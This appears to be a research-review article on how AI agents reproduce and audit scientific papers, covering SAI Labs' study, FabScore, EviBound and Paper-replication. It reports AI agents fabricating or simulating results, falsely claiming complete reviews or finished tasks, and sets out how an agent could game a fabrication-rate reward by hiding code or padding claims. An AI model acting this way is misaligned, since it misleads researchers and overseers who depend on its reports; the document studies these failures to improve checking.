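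A relevant small experiment can still lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the method divides texts into segments of 4,000 tokens, and a checker with a small graphics processor measures memory on a text of that length. The text fits into one segment, so the new method does roughly the same work as the old one and saves almost no memory. "Not reproduced" would be a false refutation, because the saving should appear only with longer texts. The checker could instead measure memory at 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens to see whether the saving grows as predicted. This wouldn't confirm the sixfold saving at 128,000 tokens, but it would be evidence about the claim.

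Some papers' experiments are small enough to run in full, without a substitute. ProCreations rebuilt a benchmark from *Conformal C2ST* for statistical tests that decide whether two samples come from the same source. ProCreations reported that the new code covered all five competing methods at the paper's budgets, with 200 trials for each combination. If a test detects a difference in half of 200 trials, the standard error of that rate is about 3.5 percentage points, so the comparison can reveal fairly large discrepancies. ProCreations reported all five claims as verified. A reviewer would still need to check the new code, but the experiment measured the right quantities at the right scale.

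### SAI Labs and the 168 oral papers

SAI Labs, which a University of Chicago computer scientist co-founded, checked a different set of papers from the same conference, all 168 accepted for oral presentation (about 0.7% of the 23,918 submissions). Its agents extracted the main claims, downloaded the available code, models and data, ran experiments where possible, and compared the results with the papers. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that 92 papers had at least five testable claims, and that the agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of those 92.

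Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, also gives eight papers, but out of all 105 that SAI attempted to reproduce. The share is 7.6% with this total and 8.7% with the earlier one. Neither figure is the share of papers with correct results.

One reason is that the scores include experiments the agents never finished. Huxiu reports that the median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced, depending on the minimum number of testable claims a paper needed to be included. When SAI left out experiments that its agents hadn't run, had stopped early or couldn't fit on their hardware, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. For example, an agent might reproduce three of a paper's ten claims, fail to reproduce four and never test the other three. The paper's score is then 30% if the untested claims count against it and 43% if they don't.

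Cost probably explains many of the gaps. SAI estimated that rerunning a paper in full would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google's public cloud prices. The estimate exceeded $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and the highest was nearly $2.2 million. The $20 credit in the Hugging Face challenge would have covered about 0.2% of the median cost. But the challenge included all accepted papers, many of which may be much cheaper to rerun than the orals.

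The score is still low after the exclusions, but the remaining failures have several causes. SAI found code that wouldn't run, missing files, incomplete instructions and broken dependencies, as well as output that differed from the paper. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available. Most of these problems make a claim harder to check, which is a legitimate complaint about the authors' release. Only a difference in the output is direct evidence against the published result, and only if the agent ran the right experiment. Similar failures occurred in CORE-Bench on papers that people had already reproduced.

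The threshold makes the headline look worse too. A paper with exactly five claims has to reproduce all five to exceed 80%, since four out of five is exactly 80%. If every claim were true and an agent recovered each with probability $q$, independently of the others, it would recover all five with probability $q^5$. A success rate of 61% per claim would give

$$0.61^5 \approx 8.4\%$$

which is close to the reported share, without a single false claim in the set. This is not a good model of SAI's data, because a typical paper would then score 60%, about twice the actual median. The real failures were more frequent and more concentrated in certain papers. That pattern is what one would expect if a missing file or a broken installation blocks several claims at once, though papers with several wrong results would produce it too.

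An estimate of how many papers are wrong would need a human-checked sample of SAI's negative results and a correction for the agents' errors. It would also have to account for papers without released code. Only 104 of the 168 papers released code, and SAI largely did not examine the other 64 in this way. Their results could be better or worse than those of the papers it could test.

Some of SAI's findings are more convincing than its overall score. One paper claimed that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the version the authors released, the figure was 6.31%, about eight times as high. A checker can count parameters without repeating the training, so random seeds and a shortage of computing power can't explain the difference. The authors may have uploaded the wrong version, in which case they could resolve the discrepancy by releasing the right one.

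Another paper included a table of reliability scores from a judge model. SAI found neither that model nor a script for calculating the scores in the released code. The agent has no scores of its own to compare with the published ones, so the right verdict on the table is "inconclusive", though it is reasonable to ask the authors for the missing files.

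## Checking papers written by AI agents

Agents that write papers sometimes report results that no experiment produced. One submission to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with an AI as the main author, gives a success rate of 85.5% for a new method. The paper defines success as reaching the goal of a task within a limited number of steps, but the evaluation script adds random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 and never counts successes. A checker that only reran the script would get a number close to the published one and falsely confirm the result.

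In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues found this case with a checker that both reads and runs the code. They applied it to 144 AI-written papers that came with code.

### How FabScore reaches a verdict

In the FabScore procedure, a coding agent first lists every number in a paper's tables and results text, along with every figure, as a separate claim. It then compares the paper with the code, data files and logs. If reading doesn't settle a claim, the agent runs the relevant experiment. The 144 papers contained 6,978 claims.

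| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, saved results or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The data and procedure match, but the reported number doesn't | 3.0% |
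| No code files, or insufficient evidence | The agent can't decide | 28.8% |

"Fabrication" has a broad meaning here. A Claude model sorted the 1,174 experiment fabrications by cause and found that simulated or typed-in values had replaced part of the experiment in 44.6% of them, as in the success-rate example. Another 24.0% came from wrong formulas or metrics, and 3.5% from bugs. Most readers would call these errors mistakes if a person had made them, so the overall fabrication rate of 21.2% does not measure how often the agents deceived.

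"Verified" is also broader than "reproduced". The agent can verify a claim from the code and saved results without running anything, so it didn't necessarily reproduce half of the results. Rerunning experiments exposed few of the fabricated results. Of the 206 fabrications, 85.9% conflicted with the authors' own logs or files, and 10.2%, or about 21, with a new run. One paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the difference in its results file was 2.2.

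### High precision and unknown recall

To test FabScore, Chen and colleagues had two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, check the same 30 papers. The team recruited six people with AI research experience to review the detected fabrications. Two reviewers judged each detection independently and then agreed on a verdict.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
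| Detected fabrications | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed by the experts | 142 | 270 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Confirmed cases with the right type of fabrication | 83.8% | 92.2% |

Precision here is the share of "fabricated" verdicts that are right, so at 98.6% (142 of 144), Claude Code made very few false refutations. That figure is less certain than it would be if the detections were independent, because one script with a typed-in value can make dozens of numbers in the same paper wrong. The experts also saw the agent's label and explanation while judging, which may have made them more likely to agree.

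They didn't look for fabrications that the agents had missed, because finding them all by hand would have taken too much work. The recall, which is the share of all fabrications that FabScore detects, is therefore unknown. But the results for Codex suggest an upper limit. If both agents worked from similar lists of claims, the 30 papers contained at least 270 fabrications, and Claude Code found 142 of them:

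$$\text{recall} \le \frac{142}{270} \approx 53\%$$

Claude Code would then have missed at least 47% of the fabrications. If it caught 53% of the fabrications across all 144 papers, the 1,479 it detected would imply a total of about 2,800, or 40% of all claims. This estimate is rough because the 30 papers weren't a proportional sample of the full set.

FabScore would have labelled the missed fabrications either "verified", which is a false confirmation, or unverifiable. Nobody checked a sample of the roughly 3,500 verified claims, so the rate of false confirmations is unknown too.

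Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because of its higher precision. That makes sense if a verdict leads directly to an accusation. If a person reviews every verdict first, Codex might be the better choice, since it found 128 more confirmed fabrications, though it also raised 65 more false alarms. In 54 of Codex's 67 false alarms, the experts thought the evidence was insufficient to decide. Codex therefore usually erred by treating missing evidence as evidence against the claim, as did the social-science agents that couldn't find a file and concluded that a result had failed.

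Evaluators can measure an auditor's recall by planting errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which auditors examine 50 claims from each research agent, some of which the evaluators have deliberately corrupted. Because the evaluators know which ones, they can count those an auditor misses. They also run the test without giving auditors the research records, to see how much the records help. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make on their own, so recall may differ between the two.

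### Claims that FabScore could not decide

The overall rates combine sources whose individual rates differ widely. AI Scientist (2024), MLR-Agent (2025) and FARS (2026) are automated research systems, whereas people helped with the Agents4Science papers.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
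| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

FabScore classified 11.7% of claims in the accepted Agents4Science papers as fabricated, compared with 53.6% in the rejected ones. The rate for accepted papers is low largely because FabScore could not classify more than two thirds of their claims. Among the claims it could classify, the gap is smaller but still large, with 37% fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones.

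About five sixths of the unverifiable claims come from these 27 accepted papers. A claim can be unverifiable because the relevant code is missing or because the experiment takes too long to run. Sometimes a results file contains the published number, but no script in the repository could have produced it. The agent is instructed not to conclude that a result was fabricated just because a dataset or saved model is missing, and to try regenerating the missing file first. This protects authors with incomplete releases from false refutations, but it also puts an invented number with no code behind it in the same category as a correct result from an experiment that takes too long to run.

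FARS has the lowest fabrication rate, which Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute to newer models and a more elaborate system of cooperating agents. The AI Scientist papers use fixed datasets and code templates, which leave less room for error. The rates therefore reflect the task and the available code as much as the models' honesty.

### What reviewers miss when they read only the text

Agents4Science also used AI reviewers, which raised concerns about only 142 (13.8%) of the 1,027 fabricated claims that FabScore found in the conference's papers. They noticed about half of the data fabrications but only a tenth of the experiment fabrications. Of the 49 reviews that caught at least one fabrication, 63.3% relied on contradictions within the paper and 4.1% on a mismatch between the paper and its code. The comparison covers only fabrications that FabScore detected, so it leaves out any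 errors that the reviewers found and FabScore missed.

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) compared automated reviewers with human ones. They turned eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025 into short specifications and had six research systems write a paper from each. Three of the 48 attempts produced no manuscript, and 8 of the other 45 manuscripts were too short to review. Three automated reviewers assessed the remaining 37 and accepted 10. Human researchers, who knew that an AI had written the papers, then reviewed those 10 and noted fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews.

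This is a share of reviews, and each paper had three, so reviewers could have had doubts about as few as six of the ten papers or about all of them. Gaddipati and colleagues didn't check the experiments themselves, so some of the reviewers' doubts could have been wrong, and reviewers could have missed well-written fabrications. The results for one system, CycleResearcher, suggest that reviewers often missed them. CycleResearcher generates text without running experiments, so no new experimental result in its papers can be real. Yet reviewers flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest share of any system.

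Overall ratings from human and automated reviewers were weakly correlated (0.29), but their ratings for soundness were more strongly correlated (0.77). Both figures come from only ten papers, all of which had passed the automated review. Nobody manually reviewed the 27 papers that the automated reviewers rejected, so the study can't show whether any of those were good.

Code and logs can reveal problems that a careful reader could not find in the paper. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes an audit by Luo and colleagues of two open-source research systems. The systems had chosen favourable benchmarks, selected results after seeing the test scores, and used synthetic or reduced datasets without disclosing it. A language model detected these flaws far more reliably from the logs and code than from the paper alone. For example, if an agent runs an experiment twenty times and reports the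 best result, the log will contain all twenty runs even though the paper may mention only one.

### The alphaXiv experiment

A larger experiment on alphaXiv in autumn 2026 let agents review each other's work. Agents from 35 labs produced 936 studies in 12 weeks, with code and data attached. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and designs. One lab started a journal with agents as editors and reviewers, and the reviewers reran the code.

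Times Higher Education reports on a study in which AI reviewers that read only the manuscript overlooked errors in experimental code and often overstated null findings (results that show no effect). Running the code and data caught flaws that these reviewers had missed. Suppose a new method gets 66 of 100 questions right and the old one gets 62. A paper might conclude that the new method doesn't help. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +17 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a large improvement. A reviewer with the data can calculate this interval even if the manuscript says only that the difference wasn't significant.

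*Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news article from Báo Mới, reports that when reviewers' important objections were tested with code and data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. It's unclear whether this was the paper's conclusion or the reviewer's. If it was the paper's, about half of the papers with serious objections were wrong, and if it was the reviewer's, about half of the objections were false refutations. Either way, verdicts based on reading alone were unreliable. All 156 cases involved a serious objection, so the share doesn't apply to the full set of 936 studies.

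The experiment also led to a headline claim that agents' research was more rigorous than people's, based on scores from two AI judges. According to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, the judges compared 202 agent papers with human preprints without knowing who had written which. They gave the agents' papers 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and the human ones 7.00. If the judges worked from the text, these scores mainly reflect how rigorous a paper appears. Language models may also prefer text that resembles their own, which would raise the agents' scores.

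One check with code may not be enough either. Claude designed, ran and wrote up the studies in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) under a person's direction. A review found that a program had misread part of the data for two groups, and Claude had to recompute every comparison between groups. Rerunning the original program would have reproduced the wrong figures. Each study went through 3 to 21 rounds of review, and the second-to-last round still found substantive problems.

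### How agents' papers differ from human papers

Agents work on computers that can record every command, so a checker could see far more of their research than of a person's. The alphaXiv agents supplied code and data for every study, and Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page has a column for an automated audit of each paper's code. But such records aren't always available. Of the six systems that Gaddipati and colleagues tested, four return code with the paper, while CycleResearcher and AI Scientist-v2 return only the manuscript. Most of the systems in Ding and colleagues' survey lacked public seeds or execution traces.

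A log is also weaker evidence if the author agent could have edited it. FabScore found most fabricated results by comparing the paper with its own logs. This comparison would have missed a number that the agent had invented and also written into the log. A checker can avoid the problem by rerunning the experiment or by using records that the author agent couldn't change.

Fabrication is probably more common in agents' papers than in people's, but these studies don't establish it. Chen and colleagues ran FabScore only on AI-written papers, and the same procedure would find some mismatches between text and code in human work. Qazinform reports that a Stanford-led team used an AI tool to find objective errors in NeurIPS conference papers, and that the average rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. These include wrong formulas and calculations, some of which FabScore would count as fabrications.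 A fair comparison would apply FabScore to human and AI papers on similar topics, with similar amounts of code available.

### When the author and the checker share a model

The author and the checker may also be the same model, in which case they may miss the same errors. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors, and the author agent recognises and fixes 70 of them during self-review. A different model that also recognises 70% of errors, but with independent blind spots, would find about 21 of the remaining 30. A checker with exactly the author's blind spots would find none, because the self-review has already removed every error it can recognise.

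Real checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. Even when it uses the same model as the author, a checker starts fresh with different instructions, and it may run code that the author didn't. Some evidence of shared blind spots comes from chemistry. Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 study of ChemCrow, an agent that gives a language model chemistry tools. The study found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it might have been just as poor at judging another model's chemistry.

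Different models can also miss the same thing. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), agents reviewed a manuscript with invented data in which all the results ended in the same decimal digits. People notice this pattern easily, but only one combination of agent and model, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, noticed it. But three of the leading judges in Peng and colleagues' test mostly made different errors, so a second model can catch a good deal that the first misses.

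Gaddipati and colleagues warn that AI screening of AI research could become an echo chamber in which models reinforce each other's biases, but they didn't measure this effect. Their concern partly applies to Chen and colleagues' study, because the checker was a Claude model and some of the papers came from older Claude models. The model used as the checker also judged which fabrications the AI reviewers had noticed.

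*From Prose to Properties* (2026) relies on agents even more heavily. Agents prepared tests of research claims, and other AI reviewers checked the tests without seeing the earlier work. The only human review of any finding was by the original authors, who confirmed two errors in their papers. The study reports no measure of agreement between reviewers and warns that a passing verdict doesn't certify a claim.

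Researchers could measure shared blind spots directly by comparing how often a checker misses errors in its own model's papers and in other models' papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* has a suitable design. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each wrote 39 papers, reviewing their own work up to three times at each stage, and then all three reviewed every paper along with its code. Comparing their scores could show whether agents are more lenient towards their own papers. To measure missed errors, someone would also have to identify the errors in each paper.

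### Reproducible results in rejected papers

Even a perfect check of a paper's numbers doesn't show whether the research is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of agents' research using two questions from unpublished conference submissions. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

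Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked anything when they checked the agents' code and the raw records of the models' output. The agents had run hundreds of experiments, supplied a script to regenerate every result, and dropped promising claims when the evidence went against them. FabScore might well have verified nearly every number in both papers.

One of the papers was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given new data that differ from the data it was built for. The agent tried six statistics of its own design based on the model's internal workings, found that they gave no advantage, and drew a general negative conclusion. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original submission, called this step "a huge leap". Even if all six results are reproducible, they are weak evidence about the statistics that the agent didn't try.

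An agent that checks a paper number by number can easily miss this kind of error. FabScore's agent is instructed to skip statements without a numerical result, so it never gives a verdict on a sweeping conclusion stated only in words. The reviewers' other complaints were also about choices that a rerun leaves unchanged, such as small, hand-picked datasets and a measure that might be circular.

The evidence comes from only two papers. The graders knew an AI had written them and may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but stronger models have come out since.

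The agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections, and none recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of self-review. This doesn't show whether the reviewers were good judges of research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

### Training an author to pass the check

The agents responded to these reviews mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without changing the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer and cited its opinion in their final reports. This reviewer was an automated tool from Stanford that had recommended acceptance for early drafts. Nobody had trained the agents to satisfy these reviewers. Using a reviewer's verdicts as a training reward would give the agents a stronger incentive to satisfy the reviewer by whatever means worked.

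*The Agentic Scientist* cites work by Falck and colleagues, who used automatically generated rubrics as the reward for training an agent to replicate papers. Chen and colleagues suggest using fabrication rates as a reward, so that research agents learn to implement their experiments faithfully. They tested neither this proposal nor the concern that agents would exploit the reward.

It's easy to see how an agent could exploit such a reward, though. Suppose the reward depends on the measured fabrication rate

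$$r = \frac{F}{N}$$

where $F$ is the number of claims labelled as fabricated and $N$ is the total number of claims. A paper with 40 claims, 8 of them fabricated, has a rate of 20%. The agent could bring this down to zero by running the missing experiments. It could also leave out the scripts behind the 8 invented numbers, so that the checker finds no relevant code and labels those claims unverifiable. Or it could add 40 trivial but correct numbers, which would halve the rate to 10% and leave every invented result in place.

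Counting unverifiable claims as failures would remove the benefit of hiding code, but it would also penalise agents for honest experiments that are too expensive to rerun. It wouldn't help with fabrications that the checker labels "verified". If FabScore's recall is at most about 53%, an agent in training would often receive full reward for a fabricated number, and it could learn which kinds of fabrication the checker misses. Chen and colleagues measured the 98.6% precision on papers from agents that had not trained against FabScore, so it might not hold for agents that had.

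## Requiring evidence before a verdict

FabScore and the judge in Salunkhe and colleagues' study look for unsupported claims after the run ends. Some researchers have instead built procedures that ignore the agent's final message and accept a verdict of "reproduced" only once the stored files support it. If evidence is missing, the agent has to go back and produce it.

### How often agents claim work they haven't done

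Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example by auditing the code of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers used the logs to see which files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

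| What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It skipped files and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

The last two rows are misleading reports, and they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. Their share ranged from 59.0% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate experiment, the researchers required agents built on six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents. The delegating agents opened every file more often, but at least 83% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

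Each set also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Smyth and colleagues designed harder sets of files after simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates may be lower in everyday work.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer service, where a database shows whether the agent issued a refund or changed a booking. In 616 of 1,730 failed attempts (36%), the agent told the customer that it had done the job. Another 8,146 attempts succeeded, and if the agents claimed success in all of those, only about 7% of their success claims were false. On AppWorld, a test with personal apps such as email and payments, agents reported success in 75.8% of the failed attempts that Advani analysed, but those agents used models from the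 GPT-4o generation.

False claims made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani treats the effect of independent checking as a hypothesis, because only the telecom tasks allowed it.

Language-model judges were bad at spotting the false claims. Advani measured the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and none of the five judges scored above 0.65. They gave too much credit for confident wording. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.58 when it read the whole conversation and 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Newer judges may do better, but the higher score without the closing message supports keeping the agent's summary away from whoever grades the run.

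An agent can also cite real evidence that does not support its claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the requested change never arrived.

### EviBound and evidence that only has to exist

The simplest remedy is to require a record of the run. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, gave agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small tasks, such as training a model on a subset of a dataset. In one version, Chen prompted the agents to reflect on and criticise their own work. The agents claimed success on all eight tasks, but Chen could verify none of the claims. This version didn't require the agents to log their runs, however, so they may have done some of the work without leaving the evidence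 Chen looked for.

EviBound adds two gates. Before a run, the approval gate checks that the plan lists the files the run must produce and the measurements that count as success, and that it contains no placeholders such as "TBD". Three agents must approve the plan. After the run, the verification gate queries MLflow, a common tool for logging experiments, to check that the run exists and finished, that the required files are there, and that measurements fall within any ranges set in the plan.

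With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth. Chen also tested the verification gate alone and reports false claims on two of the eight tasks, but the case studies show that the gate rejected both. No false claim got through with either version, so the benefit of the approval gate was that it reduced wasted computing time. It may also have stopped good work, because the agents had completed and verified the blocked task with the verification gate alone.

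Chen counts a false claim when a task passes but its evidence fails validation. The validation repeats essentially the same checks as the gate, so a false-claim rate of zero is almost guaranteed. The checks are also loose, and an example plan in the paper allows any validation loss from 0 to 5. For the invented classifier with a published accuracy of 90.0%, a script could log "90.0%" without training anything and save an empty file under the model's name. It would still pass checks that the run exists, that it finished, and that the file is there.

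### From a claim to an accepted match

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) requires evidence that connects the claim in the paper being replicated to the computation. Its procedure, Paper-replication, is a set of instructions and scripts for a coding agent. The agent gets the paper's source files and data, but not the authors' code.

The agent first inventories the paper's text, figures and tables. A script stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file so that a later check can detect a copied figure. The agent then turns every computational claim it finds into a target. For each one, it records where the claim appears, which part of the method it depends on, what the run must produce, and the acceptance rule for judging the output. It must write this rule before it judges the output, so that it can't loosen the rule if the output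 fails.

Next, the agent writes out the paper's equations and its plan for implementing them. If the paper omits a detail, the agent records the question, its assumption and how it tested that assumption. It then works on one target at a time. A script records every experiment, including failed ones. A target counts as matched only if five items are stored for it, shown here for the invented classifier.

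| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Result | An accuracy of 89.4% |
| Run record | The training command, its start and finish times, its log and hashes of its output |
| Provenance | The code, settings and random seed, with the passages of the paper that justify them |
| Comparison | A difference of 0.6 points from the published 90.0%, within the recorded limit |
| Report entry | The place in the final report where the result appears |

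Other scripts then check these items and reject an output whose hash matches a figure from the paper, a result without a record of the method, and a numerical claim supported only by a similar-looking plot. The paper counts as complete when every target has matched, no target is still in progress, and the final report exists as a PDF. If the agent stops early, it receives one of ten queued prompts to reopen the files and continue.

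The script in the EviBound example would be less likely to pass these checks, because the agent would have to explain how the script implements the paper's method. But the checks confirm only that an explanation exists and is consistent with the other records. An agent that misread the learning-rate schedule could still pass this part of the check by citing the passage it misread.

### Twelve runs that all passed

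Hans and Bilionis tested the procedure on four papers about using machine learning to solve or discover physical equations. An agent built on GPT-5.4 tried to reproduce each paper three times from scratch, and each run took 1.2 to 13.0 hours. All 12 runs passed, matching all 158 targets.

The 158 targets include many claims three times, and Hans and Bilionis grouped them into 50 separate claims to compare the runs. They didn't plant any false claims, and they don't identify any of the 50 as wrong. The result is therefore decent evidence that the agent could reproduce these papers without false refutations, but, like a CORE-Bench score, it can't show how often the procedure would confirm a wrong result. They also didn't run the agent without the procedure, so it might have done just as well without it. Bilionis co-wrote one of the four papers. The other three are well known and date from 2016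 and 2017, so GPT-5.4 had probably seen code for their methods in training.

The rule for completion also favours confirmation. An agent can document that it failed to reproduce a claim, but the paper then still counts as incomplete, and the agent keeps receiving queued prompts to continue until everything matches. If a claim were wrong, these prompts would push the agent to keep changing its assumptions until some version gave the published number. A reader could at least use the stored records to see how many attempts came before the match. In these 12 runs, the agent replaced 25 earlier experiments.

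The agent also writes its own acceptance rules. To see how strict they were, Hans and Bilionis compared 39 numerical results with fixed thresholds based on the accuracy reported in the original papers. Two results missed their thresholds, one with an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1% and the other with an error of 16.4% against 10%, but the agent's rules had accepted both. The 10% threshold is a judgement call, since the original paper reported errors below 5% on clean data. With a 5% threshold, at least one more accepted result would have failed, a coefficient with an error of 7.3%. The same coefficient had errors of 0.14% and 0.014% in the other two runs.

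Different runs divided the same paper into different targets. One paper had 8 targets in two runs and 25 in the third, because the agent in the third run treated each panel of some figures as a separate target. If one panel is wrong, an agent with 25 targets would have to match that panel separately, while an agent with 8 might accept the whole figure because most of it looks right. Another paper had 9, 9 and 15 targets, and the longest list included appendix claims missing from the other two. All three runs still counted as complete, because an agent can only fail targets on its own list.

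The runs chose the same kind of acceptance rule for 36 of the 50 claims. For some of the others, one run required a number to match and another required only the right pattern. Under the second rule, a curve with the right shape but the wrong values can pass.

An evaluator could remove much of this freedom by fixing the targets and tolerances in advance, as Salunkhe and colleagues did. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the agent's result and examines where it came from, and then a fixed program, rather than the agent, compares the numbers. On 20 papers, the system graded 1,694 claims as reproduced, 76 as close and 420 as not reproduced. The program applies the same rule to every claim, but some of the 420 failures may still be due to the agent's mistakes.

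### A test with planted errors

To find out whether such a procedure can reject false claims, evaluators would have to test it on some. They could start with papers whose main results people have reproduced by hand, and prepare three copies of each. For the invented classifier, whose true accuracy is 90.0%, the copies would be as follows.

| Copy | What the evaluators change | Correct verdict | A wrong verdict would be |
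|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | Reproduced | A false refutation |
| Wrong number | The paper reports 97.0% | Not reproduced | A false confirmation |
| Flawed code | The script trains on the test images, and the paper reports the 97.0% that results | Not reproduced | A false confirmation |

The third copy tests whether the checker reads the code as well as running it. It works only with procedures that give the checker the authors' code, so for Hans and Bilionis's procedure, the evaluators would need the first two copies.

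The evaluators would have to change the number everywhere it appears, including in figures, or the agent could find the contradiction just by reading. The change must also be larger than the tolerance for a match. With a relative tolerance of 5%, any result from 89.3% upwards would confirm a false claim of 94.0%, including a sound run at 90.0%. Famous papers are unsuitable because the model may have memorized the true number.

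The test would need a fair number of papers. If a checker rejected all 30 of 30 independent planted errors, the 95% upper limit on its rate of false confirmations would still be

$$1-0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

No published study appears to have run this test on agents that reproduce papers. The closest designs test automated peer reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, each with one clean copy and three copies with planted errors that range from subtle to blatant. The clean copies are used to measure how often a reviewer reports an error that isn't there. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a simpler test with 100 errors in 10 papers. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, but the test did not measure false alarms, and nobody checked by hand that all 100 were really errors.

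*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test closer to reproduction, in which verifiers caught nearly all planted execution failures. But those verifiers worked from execution logs, while a checker that reproduces a paper has to create the evidence it judges. A mistake it makes while doing so can hide a planted error. If the classifier's true accuracy is 90.0% and the paper claims 97.0%, a checker that accidentally trains on the test images might get 97.0% and confirm the false claim with a complete set of records.

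### Evidence for a refutation

EviBound and Paper-replication both control when an agent may claim success, but a verdict of "not reproduced" needs evidence too. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reproduce 111 papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a free program for calculating the properties of materials. In early runs, the agents often skipped calculations because they wrongly decided that the program couldn't do them.

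Such a mistake can lead to a false refutation. If a paper reports results from Quantum ESPRESSO, a checker that wrongly believes the software could not have produced them has a seemingly good reason to refute the paper.

Huang added two short text files, one about the program's commands and one about choosing pseudopotentials, which are simplified descriptions of atoms that the calculations need. Huang also added a rule that agents must consult the files before declaring that the program lacked a capability. On a set of 15 papers, these changes removed the false refusals. Agents attempted calculations of atomic vibrations on five papers, up from three. Huang introduced the files and the rule together, so it's unclear whether either would have been enough alone.

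The overall results can hide false refusals, in which an agent wrongly declares a calculation impossible. Agents matched 75.8% of 571 numerical claims to within 5%, but they chose which claims were in scope, and Huang excluded the rest from the papers' grades. Excluding untested claims can also raise a score, as it did in SAI Labs' study.

One of the agents' criticisms shows what good evidence for a refutation looks like. A paper reported 571 millielectronvolts for the splitting of energy levels in tungsten disulfide, and the agent got 429. The agent also calculated the splitting for a related material, molybdenum disulfide, and came within 2% of the same paper's value, which makes a general mistake in its setup much less likely. Huang later looked up experimental values for tungsten disulfide, which are 400 to 410, close to the agent's result. A checker of machine-learning papers could similarly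 start by reproducing the older method's 86.0%. If it succeeds but gets 81.0% for the new method, the data and evaluation code are less likely to be at fault, though the checker may still have misread the new method.

Completed calculations can still lead to a wrong criticism. In a more detailed study of one paper about tiny transistors, an agent ran new calculations of atomic vibrations and drew a straight line through three of the frequencies. The line gave a negative value, which the agent treated as a finding. A reader reviewing Huang's manuscript noticed that the negative value came from the choice of a straight line, and Huang corrected the error. Every calculation had taken place, so a gate that checked only for records would have let the criticism through.

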